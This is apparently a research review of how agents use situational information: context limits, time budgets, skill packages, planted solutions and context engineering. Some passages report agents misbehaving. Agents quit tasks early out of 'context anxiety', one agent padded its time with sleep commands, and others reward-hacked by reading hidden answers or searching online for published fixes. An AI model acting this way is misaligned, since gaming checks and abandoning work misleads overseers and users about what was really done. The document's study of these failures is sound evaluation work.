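Information about a limit can also make an agent give up too soon. In 2025 the AI company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model tracked its context window. Fortune (2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5 began summarising its work and making quicker decisions as it approached the limit. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of context left. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

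*The model that learned to worry*, a second-hand account by fischerafael, reports that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. When Cognition enabled a window of a million tokens but used only 200,000 of them, the model stopped rushing. If the account is accurate, the model's belief about the limit caused the rushing, since the space it used was no larger. Anthropic describes the same problem in its own long coding runs. Summarising the history wasn't enough to stop Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, so the harness had to clear the window and hand over to a fresh agent. The problem largely disappeared with Opus 4.5. These reports all describe changes in behaviour, but none measures the effect on task success.

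*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured success on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk. Six models made 1,585 attempts at puzzles whose solutions fit within their output limits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up with a complaint about length or capacity in 73% of its failures, DeepSeek R1 in 66% and Sonnet 4.5 in 11%. After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15.3 points lower when a model expressed concern about length or capacity.

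That figure doesn't show how much these complaints reduce performance. A model that abandons a puzzle fails it by definition, and the complaints may be most common on puzzles the model would have failed anyway. The researchers also didn't vary the information the models had about their limits. However, after they trained a small open model on successful solutions without such complaints, it became less likely to give up. Its accuracy on five-disk puzzles rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, a gain of only two puzzles out of 30.

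The most relevant experiment on current models is in NVIDIA's *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), which gave four models 90 research questions about US government finances, with context windows from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. In one setup, the harness summarised older material automatically. In the other, the model could summarise its own history and had a live indicator of how full the window was, advice to consider summarising only when it was 85% full, and a warning when space ran short. With a 32,000-token window, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% in the first setup and 56% in the second. Because the second setup added a capability as well as information, this gain can't be attributed to the indicator.

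When warned about space in a 64,000-token window, most of the models usually made room and carried on, while Claude Opus 5.5 mostly returned an answer and stopped. With small windows, Opus 5.5 also scored lower in this setup than with automatic summaries. Later Claude models can evidently still react to a warning about space, despite the improvement Anthropic saw in Opus 4.5.

Devoto and colleagues also removed the advice to wait until the window was 85% full before summarizing. With a window of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 then typically made its first summary when the window was 29% full, instead of about 84%, and Opus 5.5 made its first at 16%. With windows of that size or larger, Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about eight points lower than with automatic summaries, while GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss. Eight points is about seven questions out of 90, and the researchers warn that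 small differences may not be significant. Still, this is the best evidence that reacting too early to a limit lowers success, and that a line of advice can affect how a model uses the figure it is given.

### Newer models without reminders

AgentTime's main experiment tested whether recent agents can keep to a working time they are told only once. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks and added one sentence to each, asking the agent to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock but got no reminders.

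| Agent | Finished within 5% of the requested time | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |

Astra can evidently pace itself from a single instruction, while Fable mostly takes as long as the task seems to need. The difference comes mainly from the models, since it persisted when the researchers swapped their harnesses. But Astra doesn't always use the time to work. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command.

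More working time seldom improved the result. Scores rose on only 23% to 25% of tasks between the shortest and longest requested times, and stayed the same on more than 60%. Each agent tried each task once at each requested time, so some of these changes are due to chance. Telling an agent it has plenty of time left is therefore unlikely to help on most tasks, although it may help on a few. On one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Agents could also exceed the requested time without penalty, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would submit in time under a strict limit.

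Planning around a limit also requires an agent to judge how much more it will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier agents estimate this at every step and raise an alarm when they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept using their budget on tasks they would probably fail. Agents that were better at the tasks were only somewhat better at these estimates (a correlation of about 0.35), so better models won't necessarily be much better planners.

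Recent models differ widely in how well they act on a stated limit, and some no longer need constant reminders of the time. No model can plan around a limit that the harness hides, so revealing the limit becomes less useful only if the model works fast enough to finish before the cut-off.

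## Written skills and procedural knowledge

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a type of task. Unlike a count of remaining steps, which is purely a fact about the agent's situation, most skills mix facts about tools and data with advice on how to do the work. Some studies have found large gains from skills, but only part of those gains can count as evidence about situational context.

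### Inside a skill package

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder containing a SKILL.md file, with optional subfolders for scripts, reference documents and templates. SKILL.md starts with a few lines of metadata, including a name and a short description, followed by the instructions.

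At the start of a session, the harness shows the agent only the name and description of each installed skill. If one looks relevant, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md and then opens the other files as it needs them. Dozens of installed skills therefore take up little of the context window, but the agent gets almost nothing from a skill it doesn't open.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skills, including some duplicates. The median SKILL.md is only about 1,200 tokens, and 60% of the packages they could download consist of a single file.

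Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) says that skills should supply "procedural knowledge and organizational context". One skill that Li and colleagues tested, for analysing investment funds' regulatory filings, contains both. It lists the addresses of the US regulator's data service and describes the layout of the filings, which are facts about a tool and its data. It also explains how to compare filings from different quarters, which is procedural knowledge. Agents never completed the task without the skill and passed 68.5% of the time with it. These results don't show which kind of material the agents needed.

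### SkillsBench

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours. Each task consists of written instructions, a container with the necessary files, one or more skills, and a program that checks the result. In one task, the agent has to identify an earthquake in a catalogue and calculate its distance from a plate boundary. The answer has to pass all eight of the checker's tests.

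Li and colleagues compared three conditions: no skills, human-written skills, and agent-written skills. The instructions never name a skill, so the agent decides whether to open one. Three agents were tested in all three conditions, with three attempts at each task.

| Agent and model | No skills | Human-written skills | Agent-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% (+18.2) | 34.9% (−8.1) |
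| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% (+19.7) | 35.5% (−11.3) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% (+24.8) | 24.5% (−11.5) |

Li and colleagues tested human-written skills with 18 combinations of model and harness. Performance improved in all 18, by 4.1 to 25.7 points and by 16.6 on average, which is too consistent to be noise. The first version of the study, from February 2026, reported smaller effects. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) lists an earlier version with 86 tasks and seven combinations.

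A typical user should expect smaller gains than these figures suggest. Reviewers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average covers tasks chosen partly because skills help with them. Li and colleagues also picked skills from the top quarter by their own quality score. They had no control with irrelevant text of the same length, so they can't rule out that some of the gain came from having more text to read.

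### Skills that agents write for themselves

The third condition takes two sessions. In the first, an agent gets the task's instructions and files and one skill, Anthropic's guide to writing skills. Li and colleagues tell it to write skills for this type of task without solving the task itself. In the second, a fresh agent attempts the task with only the new skills and can't see the first agent's reasoning.

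In a sample of 12 Codex and Gemini runs, Li and colleagues found that 10 never opened or mentioned the skills the agents had written for themselves, so bad advice in those skills may not explain the lower scores. An agent that ignores a skill should do about as well as one that has none, which can explain why scores didn't rise but not why they fell by more than 11 points. Missing results may account for a little of the drop, since 3 to 8 of the 261 runs per agent had no score and the pass rates divide by a fixed total.

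The Claude Code runs had a different problem, because both sessions shared a sandbox. In one case, the skill-writing used up the run before the second agent produced anything.

Some of the advice was bad, though. For a task about a 3D-scanned object, the first agent wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The second agent ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill includes a warning against this assumption. The error was partly due to the task, and its maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too.

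*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) found much less harm in a newer test of a similar condition, in which GPT-6 Luna made five attempts at each of 83 SkillsBench tasks. The pass rate was 45.5% without skills and 42.9% with skills the agent had written for itself, a difference of 11 attempts out of 415. Self-written skills probably have little effect on average, much like context files that an agent generates by inspecting a project. The larger losses that Li and colleagues found seem to depend on how they set up the two sessions.

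### Length and subject

Li and colleagues conclude that short, focused skills work better than exhaustive ones. Tasks with the shortest skills gained 19.0 points and those with medium-length skills 21.5, compared with 14.5 for long skills and 0.7 for the longest. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, about half as much as tasks with fewer.

This is weak evidence for writing shorter skills, because the comparison is between different tasks. Complicated tasks may have longer skills, and the group with the longest skills has only five tasks. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a better test because it gave agents the same knowledge in different forms for 82 of these tasks. It put all the text of a skill in one file, or split it into a short main file and several supporting files. Agents consulted more than three times as many separate resources with the split version,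 but passed only 17 more attempts out of 410. That difference is slightly more than one standard error if the attempts are independent. The content of a skill seems to matter more than its arrangement, at least for this choice of layout.

The differences between subjects are more convincing, because the two studies broadly agree on them. The table shows the gain from human-written skills in percentage points.

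| Subject | Li and colleagues, 18 combinations | Tao and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Natural science | +28.8 | +17.1 |
| Media production | +24.1 | +13.3 |
| Cybersecurity | +18.9 | +17.2 |
| Industrial systems | +15.7 | +18.2 |
| Finance | +14.2 | +8.9 |
| Office work | +12.6 | +1.4 |
| Software engineering | +11.6 | +7.1 |
| Mathematics | +9.7 | +4.0 |

Each subject has between 5 and 16 tasks, so the exact order means little. But software, office work and mathematics are in the bottom half of both columns. Li and colleagues suggest that models already know these fields well from training. Room for improvement doesn't explain the pattern, since agents without skills scored about the same in natural science (42.0%) as in mathematics (45.7%).

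### Did the skills give away the answers?

A skill that someone wrote for a benchmark task might contain the solution. To prevent this, Li and colleagues ban file names, paths, constants, expected outputs and exact command sequences that are specific to a task, and require each skill to address a whole class of problems. An automated check and a human reviewer look for violations. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, has a similar rule, but outsiders can't verify that its skills comply because several belong to the project's partners and remain private.

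*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reports a subtler leak, found by inspecting SkillsBench's source code. In three tasks, the checker enforces a requirement or definition that appears in the skill but not in the task's instructions.

The earthquake task is one of them. The checker accepts only distances within 10 metres of a reference answer calculated with a particular map projection, which the skill names but the instructions don't. Zhang and Long ran the checker on three distances for the same earthquake. It rejected the great-circle distance of 3,553 km, the usual measure of distance over the Earth's surface, and a distance based on the projection common in web maps. It accepted only the 3,878 km calculated with the specified projection. Li and colleagues had attributed one run's answer of 3,562 km to the agent using the wrong coordinates for the plate boundary,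 but that answer is so close to the great-circle distance that the undisclosed projection is a likelier cause.

In the second task, the checker reads the stored results of spreadsheet formulas, so a workbook with correct formulas fails if they were not calculated before it was saved. The third task is about floods but does not define a flood. Skills raised the pass rate on these three tasks by an average of 74.6 points, compared with 18.7 points across all the runs that Zhang and Long analysed. Without the three tasks, the average gain is 16.1 points.

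There may be more such cases, because the audit was incomplete. The two tasks with the largest gains are still unexamined, and Li and colleagues observe that some of the most effective skills contain the exact file format that the checker inspects. But leaks can't explain the whole gain. Without the ten tasks that improved most, which gained 67 points on average, the other 77 still gain about ten points on average. Excluding all ten is a strict test, since some of them surely improved for legitimate reasons.

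Zhang and Long also examined whether skills do harm. Li and colleagues had reported lower scores with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. In Zhang and Long's reanalysis, scores improved significantly on 26 tasks and fell significantly on none. However, each task had at most three attempts per condition, so the reanalysis could have detected only a large loss on any one task.

### Skills for ordinary repositories

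The results on everyday programming are very different. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 98 public skills for software work with a real GitHub project. A model read each skill and wrote ten tasks designed to use it. Four combinations of agent and model attempted every task once with the skill and once without, giving 3,920 pairs of attempts. The harness always loaded the full skill, so agents couldn't overlook it.

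On average, agents passed 76.6% of the checks without the skill and 76.9% with it. Of the 98 skills, four significantly improved performance, two significantly reduced it, and 92 had no significant effect. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant results in 98 tests, so some of the six are probably due to chance.

Two of the effects look real because they are large and appear with all four agents. A skill for Viper, a library that manages a program's settings, raised the share of checks passed by 17.7 percentage points. Without the skill, in half of their runs, agents wrote their own code for reading settings instead of using the library, and that code failed some of the tests. A skill for asyncio, a Python system for running several operations at once, lowered the share by 17.0 points.

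The tasks were based on the skills, so the skills should have helped. But the model that wrote the tasks also listed the files to change and the conditions for success, so an agent without the skill may already have had its most useful parts. The skills also covered public tools that models know from training. The selection process for SkillsBench's software tasks, by contrast, removed those where skills made no difference.

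A skill can also override more specific information. In one task, the agent had to create four workflow files in a folder called ci. The skill's template put such files in .github/workflows, the folder from which GitHub normally runs them. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 passed all 16 checks without the skill. With the skill, it put the files in the template's folder and failed 14. Of the 118 pairs in which the skill lowered the score by 50 points or more, 39 involved a missing or misplaced file.

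### Skills refined by trial and error

Tao and colleagues built Skill∞, a system that improves skills automatically. It starts with a nearly empty skill for each task. An agent attempts the task, and a second agent running on the same model reads the record, works out what went wrong and writes one or two revised skills. A separate reviewer rejects revisions that change nothing important or that the agent never opens. The system creates up to four revisions of each skill. The second agent's instructions are also a skill, which the system had already improved in the same way.

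| GPT-6 Luna in Codex, 83 tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skills | 45.5% |
| Human-written skills | 56.4% |
| Skills refined by Skill∞ | 60.7% |

The gain over having no skills is large, but the 4.3-point lead over human-written skills is less certain. It amounts to 18 of 415 attempts, a little over one standard error if the attempts are independent. Refined skills also scored higher with an older model (66.5% to 61.2%) and with a different harness (56.9% to 53.3%), so luck is a less likely explanation.

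Leakage is a bigger concern here than with human-written skills because each refined skill serves a single task and scores from an automatic checker guide its revisions. The system can therefore learn by trial and error what passes the checker. *SkillRevise* (2026), a similar project, found no direct answers in the skills it audited but acknowledges that such feedback can encourage overfitting to the visible checks.

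The results by subject suggest that trial and error supplies some kinds of knowledge better than others. Refined skills beat human-written ones by 52 points in mathematics, though on only five tasks, and by about 19 points in software. They trailed by 10 points in natural science, 11 in finance and 17 in cybersecurity. In those three fields, a skill often depends on a convention or data source that a human author can write down but an agent might not find in a few attempts.

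### How much of the gain is situational

No study has separated the facts in skills from the know-how and tested each. SkillsBench is also a poor test of situational facts, because its leakage rules ban the file names, paths and constants of a particular task, which are the details that describe an agent's immediate surroundings. The facts that remain are mostly general ones about public tools, data services and file formats.

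Situational facts can still matter a great deal. Zhang and Long found three tasks with undisclosed requirements. These requirements are facts about how the checker works, and an agent has almost no way to discover them, so *q* in the formula for V is close to zero. Removing those tasks lowers the average gain by 2.6 points, or about a seventh. This is only a rough measure of how much such facts contribute, because the skills for those tasks also give advice, and other skills contain useful facts, such as the addresses of the regulator's data service. Some skills also include working scripts, which are an added capability. A reasonable guess is that situational facts account for well under half of the gain on SkillsBench, and that most of it comes from telling or showing the agent how to do the task.

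Han and colleagues report a case in which an agent had the relevant fact about its environment but lacked the habit of acting on it. In one group of tasks, the project's test program, Vitest, was not installed. Codex with GPT-5.4-mini got an error message about this, but it installed the necessary software in only four of ten tasks and otherwise submitted untested code. With a skill on testing, it installed the software in all ten, and the share of checks passed rose by 41 percentage points. The other three agents usually installed the software without the skill, which gave them no consistent benefit.

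### Recipes for a physics laboratory

HERA, an agent that runs physics experiments, separates the two kinds of information most clearly (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, *HERA*, October 2026). It measures tiny electronic devices at temperatures near absolute zero. Each device has a card that gives its wiring and safety limits, and a separate card describes the instruments. HERA also has a library of measurement recipes, worked examples, physics papers and rules about how much evidence a conclusion needs.

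Gomez and colleagues removed the library but kept the cards, the software tools with their reference, and the safety limits, so both versions of the agent had the same situational facts. The agent had to determine how the four sheets of carbon atoms in a graphene device were stacked. An expert had already measured the device and sealed the answer.

| Model | With the library | Without the library |
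|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Two sessions, both correct | One session, correct but poorly supported |
| Claude Opus 5 | One session, correct but less confident than the expert | One session, wrong |

Five sessions are far too few to estimate a success rate, so the expert's detailed grades are more informative. Both models chose sensible measurements with or without the library, which suggests that the cards and tool reference were enough for planning. Without the library, they took too little data and misread more of it. Opus 5 reached the wrong answer partly because it was wrong about how one of the candidate structures conducts electricity. The expert judged that both sessions without the library either needed new measurements or did not answer the question, while two of the three with it answered the question without further work. He had helped write the recipes and recognised the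 device when he graded whole sessions. However, he graded individual claims without knowing which session they came from, and a second expert also graded every session with the library above both sessions without it.

To get more data, Gomez and colleagues had six models repeatedly design the experiment's main measurement without running it. They scored each of 239 designs from 0 to 1 by how well it could distinguish the possible structures. All six models scored higher on average with the library (p = 0.0004), and the typical design needed 4.4 hours instead of 5.5.

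Much of this gain may come from a recipe's advice on how to space the measurements. The signal repeats at regular intervals in one divided by the magnetic field, so the recipe suggests spacing measurements evenly in that quantity rather than in the field itself. Of the 120 designs that models made without the library, 21 used this spacing anyway. Those 21 scored 0.97 on average, as good as the designs made with the recipes.

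## When agents see useful information and do not use it

An agent can fail to use helpful information that is available to it. In more than half of Vercel's test cases, the agent never loaded the documentation skill it had. In April 2026, researchers measured this problem directly by placing complete solutions where agents would come across them. The exploration instruction that raised gpt-oss-120b's Terminal-Bench score came from the same study. The researchers say that agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate something relevant that they weren't expecting.

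### A command that returns the solution

AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail and the payment service Venmo. In one task, the agent has to message the user's roommates and friends who don't have a Venmo account. The agent works in a terminal, where a single command, cli, gives access to all the apps. The prompt tells it to open the command's help page first to see what is available.

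The researchers added an entry called "solution" to that page. Its documentation reads "returns the complete solution to this task", and an agent could run it by typing two words. They counted a discovery when this information appeared in the terminal and an interaction when the agent ran the command.

In the Venmo task, gpt-oss-120b opened the help page and listed the apps in its reasoning, including "solution". It then decided it needed the phone app, went to look up the user's contacts and never ran the solution command. Across all tasks, the model saw the documentation in 97.54% of runs and acted on it in 0.53%. Those percentages match 556 and three runs out of 570, which would be ten attempts at each of 57 tasks.

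For SWE-bench Verified and the original 80-task version of Terminal-Bench, the researchers put the solution in a file in the agent's working directory.

| Benchmark and model | Pass rate, no solution planted | Pass rate, solution planted | Saw it | Interacted with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 44.5% | 55.9% | 81.2% | 37.1% |
| Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 44.6% | 62.0% | 78.6% | 49.9% |
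| SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b | 45.9% | 46.9% | 98.2% | 17.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GLM-4.7 | 63.1% | 63.5% | 53.4% | 5.9% |
| AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b | 40.5% | 43.1% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld, GLM-4.7 | 63.3% | 62.3% | 100% | 0.3% |

On Terminal-Bench, the agents tended to use the file inconsistently rather than ignore it entirely. In ten attempts at each task, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the file at least once on 82.5% of tasks. On AppWorld, it ran the solution command at least once on only 5.3% of tasks.

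### The value of a fact that agents may ignore

The formula for V assumes that an agent that has a fact will use it. Let *u* be the share of runs in which it does. If ignoring the fact costs nothing, and agents use it as often on easy tasks as on hard ones, the formula becomes

V = *u*[(1 − *q*)(*p* − *r*) + *qc*]

An ablation therefore measures how much a fact helps an agent with a given tendency to use it. The Terminal-Bench results fit this fairly well, since GLM-4.7 interacted with the planted solution file more often than gpt-oss-120b and gained more from it (17.4 points against 11.4). When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to look for the file and run it, the model interacted with it in 95% of runs and passed 81.7% of tasks. This instruction raised its gain over runs with no planted solution from 11.4 points to 37.

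The SWE-bench Verified results fit less well, because gpt-oss-120b interacted with the file in 17% of runs but gained only one point. It may have looked at the solution without applying it, or looked at it mainly on tasks it would have passed anyway.

On AppWorld, agents interacted with the complete solution only three times in 570 runs, so it could add at most half a percentage point to the pass rate. Someone who compared only the pass rates would conclude that having the solution barely helped. A null result can therefore mean that agents ignored useful information. Counting how often agents act on the information can rule this out, as it did for context files in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues.

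Inattention also lowers *q*, because finding a fact by exploring helps an agent only if it then uses the fact. This makes it more valuable to state the fact in the prompt. gpt-oss-120b passed 76.3% of tasks when the task prompt contained the solution. When the solution was in a file instead, the agent came across the file in 81% of runs, but its pass rate was 20 points lower. So it may be worth putting information in the prompt even if the agent would find it anyway.

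### Reasoning effort, tools and training

More reasoning made agents more likely to use the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the file in 11.1% of runs at low reasoning effort, 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. It never ran the AppWorld command at low or medium effort.

Telling the agent to explore and then investigate every file it found also raised interaction on Terminal-Bench, from 23.1% to 37.1%. The researchers used this wording in their main Terminal-Bench tests, so gpt-oss-120b ignored the file in more than half of the runs in which it saw it, despite being told to examine it. A more explicit file name did not increase interaction on SWE-bench Verified, where the rate was 8.4% with the name SOLUTION.sh and 7.0% with a name that included an instruction to read the solution first.

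Giving agents a file-editing tool in addition to bash lowered interaction in all four comparisons on SWE-bench Verified. With gpt-oss-120b in the SWE-agent harness, interaction fell from 16.0% to 8.4%. Yet the tool raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks in all three comparisons that include those scores, once from 5.8% to 50.8%. The tool is therefore an exception to the researchers' conclusion that the settings that produce the most curiosity also produce the best scores on the unmodified benchmarks, though the conclusion holds for their prompts.

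To study the effect of training, the researchers fine-tuned Cohere's model Command A Reasoning on records of successful runs, making one version from terminal tasks, one from AppWorld tasks and one from code repairs. When tested on AppWorld, the version trained on AppWorld ran the solution command in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the version trained on terminal tasks. The researchers repeated the training three times for each of these two versions, and the ranges of their results did not overlap.

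The researchers suggest that narrow training makes agents less curious, since AppWorld's tasks resemble only about 5% of those in Terminal-Bench. On the other two benchmarks, however, agents trained on the same type of task interacted more, so only the AppWorld results support this suggestion.

### Irrelevant, a trap, cheating or habit

The agents' scores with explicit instructions show that they could use the solutions. To learn why they usually didn't, the researchers had GLM-4.7 read the agents' reasoning in the three turns after each time they saw a solution and classify their reactions. The researchers checked 50 of these classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct in all of them. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b in runs where it saw the solution but didn't interact with it.

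| Reaction in the written reasoning | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned the solution | 50.0% | 96.8% | 78.3% |
| Mentioned it but made no plan to use it | 44.6% | 0.8% | 21.0% |
| Suspected a trap | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preferred its own approach | 4.9% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Planned to use it but never did | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-4.7 also expressed no suspicion of a trap in its own runs, and in 99.6% of its AppWorld runs it never mentioned the solution. Judging by the written reasoning, suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain why the solution went unused.

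An agent may register a solution without mentioning it in its written reasoning, though. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can detect from a model's internal activity that the model needs a tool, even when it doesn't call one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) traces most failures to call a needed tool to the step between recognising the need and acting on it.

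The experiments do less to rule out the possibility that agents ignored the information because they worried that using it might be cheating. The classifier had no category for this concern, and the closest category, a preference for the agent's own approach, would include only agents that stated their reason. The high scores under explicit instructions don't rule it out either, because telling an agent to run the file also gives it permission to do so.

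In a better test, the researchers sent gpt-oss-120b a message when it first saw the file, asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant. This raised interaction from 37.1% to 53.3%. The message didn't give permission to use the file, so its effect suggests that the agent often hadn't considered the file, though an agent could also take a question at that moment as a hint. On Terminal-Bench, agents were also instructed to investigate every file, which is further evidence that reluctance to cheat wasn't the reason. AppWorld had no such instruction, so agents there may have been reluctant to cheat without saying so.

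An agent may also have dismissed the solution as irrelevant. In the Venmo example, the agent seems to have treated "solution" as one more app and picked the app that matched the request. The experiments can't distinguish a quick, unwritten judgment like this from a failure to notice the solution.

The curiosity researchers favour habit as the explanation. In the successful runs used for training, the results of each command fit the plan, so a model may learn to fetch the information its plan needs and ignore the rest. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gives this some support. It reports that, as fine-tuning goes on, agents in many settings increasingly persist with unsuitable actions after their task is replaced. But the curiosity researchers also tried three kinds of training examples meant to teach agents to react to surprises, and none raised interaction. Habit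 is still the most plausible explanation, but they haven't shown that changing it solves the problem.

### Ordinary facts that agents overlook

An agent in a real workplace won't find a complete solution left for it, and it might handle ordinary facts better. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on AppWorld and 30 on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. In 10 of the AppWorld failures and 20 of the ALFWorld failures, the agent already had the information it needed but acted against it. In another 11 AppWorld failures and 8 ALFWorld failures, it had never obtained the information. One agent, asked to delete a payment card from all the user's apps, deleted it from one and never checked the others.

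Their remedy pauses the agent before any action that changes something. A second agent searches the record for overlooked facts, looks up missing ones and blocks the action if it conflicts with them. On AppWorld's harder tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6%. The system also finds new information and tells the main agent to explore more, so the 20.6-point gain can't be attributed to catching overlooked facts alone. Extra checking alone probably doesn't explain the gain either, since having the agent critique its own actions lowered success on the easier tasks from 63.7% to 60.1%.

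Agents sometimes fail to use information because they lack the skill to do so. On *LifePlanner* (2026), a benchmark of geographical planning with social media data, agents often retrieve the right evidence but can't turn it into a plan that meets every constraint. Reminding them of the evidence would not necessarily help.

Models can also differ sharply in how they respond to the same facts. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) gave six models a tool for reading sections of a patient's chart. All six retrieved much the same information. Five scored 2.5 to 20.3 points higher than without the tool, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 5%.

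### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the planted-solution experiment on the same three benchmarks with a leading 2026 model. The closest test is *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), which hid answers to games such as Wordle and Sudoku in a simulated file system. Twelve models each played series of three games. The share of series in which a model read the answer ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4 to 56.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with gpt-oss-120b at 11%.

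These figures don't separate finding a file from using it, so a low rate may mean that the model never looked. Roth and colleagues also score reading the answer in the opposite way from the curiosity researchers. They count it as reward hacking, meaning earning a good score without doing the task as intended, though they concede that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. When they explicitly forbade hacking, all five models they tested did less of it. Some models may therefore leave the answer unread because they treat reading it as against the rules.

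Other recent models look for answers. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports tests by Cursor, which makes a coding agent and its own models. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting found the published fix online in 57% of 731 runs. Cursor then removed the projects' histories and blocked most internet access.

| Model | Answers within reach | Answers sealed off | Difference |
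|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum reasoning | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | under 1 point |

Access to the same answers raised Opus 4.8's score by 14 points and Opus 4.6's by almost nothing, as the formula predicts if the two models differ mainly in *u*. The restrictions also blocked legitimate uses of the web, so these differences only approximate the answers' effect. Cursor had little commercial reason to exaggerate them, since the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, dropped the most.

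Training may also teach agents to ignore useful information. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that learned to exploit reference solutions left in their training environments. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), Gui tested nine models on 20 difficult programming tasks after removing the answers. Nearly all of the models still searched for an existing answer, mostly on the hardest tasks, and Gui attributes this to training environments that had leaked answers. If training with leaked answers teaches agents to search for solutions even when none are available, training on clean examples could teach them to ignore solutions they are shown.

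Unlike the other models in Gui's test, Opus 4.8 almost never searched, though it did in most of Cursor's runs. Gui's harness allowed the models only to read and plan, and Jain notes that how often models search this way depends on the prompt. An agent's tendency to use what it finds can evidently change with the setup, so a value of *u* measured in one harness may not hold in another.

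## Company reports on context engineering and the cost of long contexts

An agent that overlooks a useful fact might notice it if there were less text around it. Companies that build agents address this problem through context engineering, which means choosing what information enters a model's context window, when, and in what form. That information includes situational context, along with the conversation so far, search results, test logs and notes from earlier work.

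### A term from June 2025

*The Case Against Multi-Agents* (2025), a social media thread of 15 June, credits Cognition, the maker of Devin, with coining the term "context engineering". In a passage in *Context Engineering* (2025), Cognition describes prompt engineering as wording a task well for a chatbot, and context engineering as doing this automatically in a system that keeps changing. According to a timeline in Moda Labs' *Context Engineering*, Shopify's chief executive Tobi Lütke endorsed the term on 19 June, and Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, did so on 25 June. The Decoder's *Shopify CEO and ex-OpenAI researcher agree that context engineering beats prompt engineering* reported that Karpathy also warned that too much or irrelevant context can raise costs and lower performance.

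Willison (2025) shared the writer Drew Breunig's list of four ways that contexts fail. In "poisoning", an error enters the context and the model keeps referring to it. In "distraction", the context grows so long that the model relies on it too heavily and underuses what it learned in training. In "confusion", superfluous material makes the answer worse. In "clash", parts of the context conflict, as when a context file contradicts the code.

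### Less text at the start

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all now advise giving an agent a little information at the start and letting it fetch the rest. In late 2024, Cursor's coding agent began each session with the project's folder layout, code snippets that matched the request and compressed versions of any attached files. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* (April 2026) that Cursor dropped most of this as models got better at finding their own context. Cursor still supplies the operating system, the project's git status (which files have uncommitted changes), and the files the user has open or viewed recently. An agent could get the operating system and git status with a command each, but it couldn't tell from the project's code what the user was just looking at.

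Cursor's decision to drop the folder layout is consistent with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that an overview of the code did not help agents reach the right files sooner. However, Heule and Katz give no test results for the items Cursor removed or kept.

The posts from these three companies and from Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, contain more advice than measurement.

| Company | Measured | Observed in use | Recommended |
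|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | No new results | With its own notes, Claude continued a game of Pokémon after its context was cleared | Use the smallest set of useful tokens; clear old tool results |
| Manus, July 2025 | About 50 tool calls per task; 100 input tokens for each output token | Agents repeat fewer mistakes when failed actions stay in view | Keep the start of the prompt unchanged; store long material in files |
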